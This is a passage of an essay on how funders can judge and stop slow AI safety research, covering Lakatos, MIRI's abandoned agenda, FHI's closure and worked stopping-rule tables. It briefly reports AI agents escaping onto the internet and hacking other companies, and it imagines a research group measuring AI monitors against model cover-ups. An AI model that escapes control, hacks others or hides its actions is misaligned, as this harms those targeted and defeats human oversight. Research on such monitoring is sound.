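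Even a good comparison with rejected applicants has two limits. If those applicants join another fellowship, the study measures how much better one programme is than the other, not how much good the programmes do together. It also can't show whether an employer would otherwise have found someone equally good. To help find out, evaluators could ask employers, at the time of each hire, who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done without the person they chose.

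Programmes in other fields have run randomised trials. Malengo, which helps Ugandan students study in Germany, has early results from one, and 89 percent of its students answered its September 2025 survey. In AI safety, Kidd says the funder Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, but it hasn't published the results. ML4Good published its own assessment after Thomas-Walters's audit appeared. The assessment includes a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and ML4Good said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next course.

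## When should slow progress count as failure?

A research programme that has had five slow years rarely has a comparison group to show whether it should carry on. Around 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such cases. In his account, a research programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members won't give up, and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. Every programme runs into trouble, so Lakatos judged programmes by what these adjustments achieve. He called a programme *progressive* if its adjustments lead to predictions of new facts, some of which turn out to be correct, and *degenerating* if they only explain the trouble away.

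Newton's theory of gravity was progressive. Edmond Halley used it to predict that a comet would return in about 1758, and astronomers saw it in December of that year, after he and Newton had died. Lakatos gave Marxism as his example of a degenerating programme. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution to happen in the most industrialised society, and they explained only afterwards why it had happened in Russia.

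The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that a degenerating programme may recover. If it is reasonable to wait one more year, it may be just as reasonable to wait another. In 1815, for example, the chemist William Prout suggested that every atomic weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight came out at about 35.5, and Prout's supporters had no good answer for about a century. Then scientists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, about 76 percent with a weight of 35 and 24 percent with a weight of 37:

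0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 = 35.5

Lakatos agreed that his distinction between progressive and degenerating programmes set no deadline. He replied that scientists may reasonably stay with a degenerating programme if they admit how risky it is, but that journals may then refuse their papers and foundations may refuse them money. Feyerabend thought a standard that never requires anyone to stop was only decoration. Lakatos's reply is still quite useful to funders, because they don't have to show that a programme can never recover, only that the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

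### Progress without predictions

Lakatos's work on mathematics suggests a version of the test for conceptual research, which makes few empirical predictions. In his *Proofs and Refutations*, an imaginary class discusses solids with flat faces. The number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, always seems to equal 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

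One response is to say that a picture frame isn't a proper solid, which saves the formula but adds no knowledge. A better response is to ask what difference the hole makes. Mathematicians eventually found that V − E + F = 2 − 2h for a solid with h holes through it, as long as no single face has a hole in it. The new formula accounts for the picture frame and also covers shapes that nobody had been arguing about.

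By this standard, a conceptual programme is progressive if changes to its theory answer questions they weren't designed for, as logical induction did for MIRI's old problems about self-trust, and degenerating if each new definition only excludes the latest counterexample. A reviewer could list every change to a theory over five years and ask an outsider which of these two kinds each one is.

Critics have accused MIRI of something close to degeneration. The comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* quote Clara Collier's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which points out that in 2008 Yudkowsky was describing hand-coded AI systems. Today's systems are neural networks, yet MIRI's conclusions are the same. A MIRI employee replied that the argument never depended on how people build AI, and that MIRI's warnings about deception and hacking are coming true.

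There is now more evidence for MIRI's warnings. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet in mid-2026 and began hacking other companies. This supports MIRI's view over the view that AI systems would do as they were told. It is much weaker evidence for MIRI's view over that of other safety researchers who expected similar trouble but not extinction, and it has no bearing on whether MIRI's own research could have solved the problem.

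### MIRI after 2018

MIRI judged that its main research had failed. The project began in 2017 as a search for new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the training methods behind neural networks. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

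Soares didn't know whether the cause was how MIRI had done the research, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Another team could reasonably try again if MIRI had carried out a good idea badly, but not if the theory was wrong. Because MIRI kept most of the work private, outsiders have little evidence for judging which explanation is right.

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and in 2023 it turned to policy and public communication. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explains why. MIRI had once placed more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement to halt AI development, which seemed very hard to achieve. By 2023 it had lost most of its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, while the public and policymakers were taking its warnings more seriously than it had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was *TIME*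 magazine's most visited page for a week, and a US Senate forum on AI opened with a question about the probability of doom. MIRI still thought that policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of seemed worse.

One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term, and wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as work on safety standards. At the end of June 2024, the team working on MIRI's older theoretical agenda, including Scott Garrabrant, left to continue independently. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) mentions that MIRI's leaders had considered other arrangements, such as hosting the team as a separate group with its own funding.

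By 2026 MIRI was campaigning for a global halt to the development of the most advanced AI, while continuing to support a small amount of alignment research. Its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduces a daily news service and lists six new papers on technical governance and an opinion article calling for a halt. In *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares told Exame that the United States and China should monitor advanced chips as they would nuclear material.

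### Would a stopping rule have ended the research sooner?

A *stopping rule* is a condition, fixed in advance, under which a programme ends or changes direction. If MIRI had written one in 2017, the rule might have ended the research about a year earlier, depending on the wording. If it had required a concrete result by the end of 2019 that a trusted outsider could confirm in confidence, MIRI would probably not have produced one, given its disappointment that December. If the researchers had only needed to believe they were still making progress, they would have continued.

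Stopping a year earlier would have saved MIRI a useful but modest amount. MIRI spent just over $7.4 million in 2020, and only part of that went on this research. The extra year also gave MIRI stronger grounds for giving up.

If MIRI had stopped earlier, it probably wouldn't have turned to policy any sooner, because that change depended heavily on how people reacted to AI in 2023. It might have spent another year looking for a plan.

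A strict rule could also have ended MIRI's earlier research on self-trust just before logical induction solved several of its problems. Logical induction came from research on a different subject, so MIRI would probably have discovered it anyway. But someone would still have had to remember the old problems well enough to notice that logical induction solved them.

### When AI may arrive first

Soares gave slow progress as part of the reason for stopping. He argued that alignment researchers have a deadline, so they should abandon a sufficiently slow project for one that might finish in time. An agenda that needs 20 years can fail because AI arrives in 10, even if every claim in it is correct.

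In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The median answer was nine years. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that such AI arrives within M years, and that the risk of its arrival is the same every year until it does. The chance that an agenda needing T years finishes first is

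0.5^(T/M)

The table multiplies this by an invented chance that each agenda would work if it had enough time.

| Agenda | Chance of working, given enough time | Chance of working before AI arrives, if M = 9 | Chance of working before AI arrives, if M = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs 20 years | 60% | 13% | 38% |
| Needs 5 years | 20% | 14% | 18% |

The two agendas are about equally promising if M is nine years, but the slow one is twice as promising if M is 30 years. A funder could therefore drop the slow agenda because of a new forecast about AI, without learning anything about whether the agenda's theory is right.

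A programme can keep to its schedule and still become less likely to succeed. After five years, the 20-year agenda has 15 years left. If M has fallen to four by then, the chance of finishing in time has dropped from 21 percent to 7 percent.

Reviewers should record "too slow" separately from "wrong", because an agenda that is too slow today could become worthwhile again. Governments might agree to halt AI development, which MIRI hoped would give alignment researchers more time, or AI tools might do some of the remaining work faster than people could. But researchers whose theory doesn't work can use "too slow" as an excuse. That explanation is more believable if they met their earlier milestones and can say what work remained.

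### The end of FHI

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed for reasons that had little to do with slow research. In 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising money. According to Anders Sandberg, much of a £13.3 million grant from 2018 remained unspent, partly because of these restrictions.

In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough found that former staff believed the restrictions were meant to hold back their work. The faculty's chair declined to comment, and the university gave only a general statement about finding the best structures for research. According to Bostrom, the university said it was closing FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage it. But FHI was also difficult to work with. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led its programme for young researchers, wrote when he resigned in 2021 that Bostrom put his own research ahead of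 the institute's relationship with the university. Ough's article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that receives money from FHI's largest donor.

Several of FHI's projects outlived it. Its AI governance team left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Other former staff work at AI companies, in think tanks and in government. Around 2010, while the institute was doing well, FHI also began to wind down its work on the ethics of human enhancement. The topic still interested academics, but FHI expected AI and catastrophic risks to matter more.

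MIRI's history is almost the reverse. Its main research programme ended, but the organisation raised $3.4 million in its 2025 fundraiser and then received two donations worth $12.9 million. Together these roughly tripled its reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Whether an institution survives is therefore poor evidence of whether its agenda has succeeded.

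FHI's successors show that its ideas spread, but they don't show whether it did good, either. Sandberg compares them to offspring and thinks FHI was very good at producing them. Jan Leike helped create RLHF after working at FHI, and Sam Altman praised Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before co-founding OpenAI. People who think AI companies are in a dangerous race might count both as harm.

Bostrom helped to shape longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority. The writer Émile Torres, a former supporter, argues that eugenics motivates it. As evidence, Torres cited a 1996 email in which Bostrom made a racist claim about intelligence, and his 2023 apology for it. The university investigated and concluded that Bostrom did not hold racist views and that the apology was sincere. Nobody can tell from the email whether FHI's arguments about extinction were sound,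 but the controversy further damaged FHI's reputation.

Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020. Closing it then might have let the staff move together to a new organisation before the hiring freeze dispersed them.

### Writing a stopping rule

Oxford's philosophy faculty was independent of FHI's researchers and could close the institute, but it seems to have judged FHI mainly on its administration. A stopping rule should therefore specify what a programme will be judged on as well as who will judge it.

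The invented group that studies AI monitors planned to find a method by the end of 2029 that halves cover-ups. Its rule might contain these parts:

- **Date:** Work on the method ends on 31 December 2029 unless the judges find the evidence described below. The group may bring the date forward if AI progresses faster than expected, but may not push it back.
- **Evidence for continuing:** Cover-ups have fallen by at least a quarter in models that the researchers didn't use to develop the method. This would still miss the target of a half. New funding and the researchers' own enthusiasm don't count.
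- **Judges:** The funder appoints two outsiders in 2027, one who shares the group's premises and one who doubts them. If they disagree, the group gets a single extension of six months.
- **Preserving results:** The group keeps back enough money for three months of writing up its data, methods and failed attempts. It also describes what would justify starting again, as the discovery of two kinds of chlorine atom would have done for Prout's idea.

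A conceptual programme could use the same rule with different evidence, such as an answer to a question that its theory wasn't designed for.

How well a stopping rule works depends on how well its milestone predicts success. Suppose a funder supports 100 programmes at $1 million a year each, 10 of which would succeed after ten years, and drops every programme that misses a milestone at year five. With a good milestone, 80 percent of the eventual successes and 20 percent of the failures might meet it, compared with 50 percent of the successes and 30 percent of the failures for a poor one.

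| | No rule | Good milestone | Poor milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes that continue after year five | 100 | 26 | 32 |
| Total cost | $1,000 million | $630 million | $660 million |
| Successes | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Cost per success | $100 million | $79 million | $132 million |

Using the good milestone loses two successes, but the funder can more than make up for them by spending the savings on new programmes, if those are equally promising. The funder would do better with no rule than with the poor milestone.

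### Paying for long shots

Like other fixed criteria, stopping rules can push researchers towards easy goals. Some AI safety researchers therefore want their field to honour ambitious attempts that fail.

The MIRI employee who defended its record in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* took this view, calling a research push in 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" although it had produced essentially nothing. This may not be the research that began in 2017, since the dates don't quite match. When a donor asked for evidence to help judge future projects, the employee answered that MIRI's estimates of its chances seemed "pretty calibrated". That may be true, but donors can't check it without a list of the projects and the chances MIRI gave them.

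A funder that backs many long-shot programmes can check its estimates of their chances of success. If 20 independent programmes each have a 10 percent chance of success, there is a 12 percent chance that all of them fail (0.9²⁰), so 20 failures would be only weak evidence that the estimates were too high. With 50 programmes, the chance is only 0.5 percent, and 50 failures would strongly suggest that the estimates were too high. For goals that are decades away, the funder would have to check its estimates of the chance of reaching the next milestone instead.

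Funders could reward some ambitious failures by giving another grant to researchers who stated their odds of success in advance, stopped on time and explained what went wrong. By this standard, MIRI would deserve credit for admitting in 2020 that its main project had largely failed, but less for its explanation, since most of the research is still private and others could repeat the same mistakes.

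Long shots also need to be independent of one another. Suppose 20 agendas can work only if AI arrives after 2045, which has a 20 percent chance, and each would then have a 50 percent chance of working. Each agenda has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 20 percent, compared with 88 percent if they were independent. A funder in this position should replace some of them with agendas that could finish in five years, even if those look less promising on their own.
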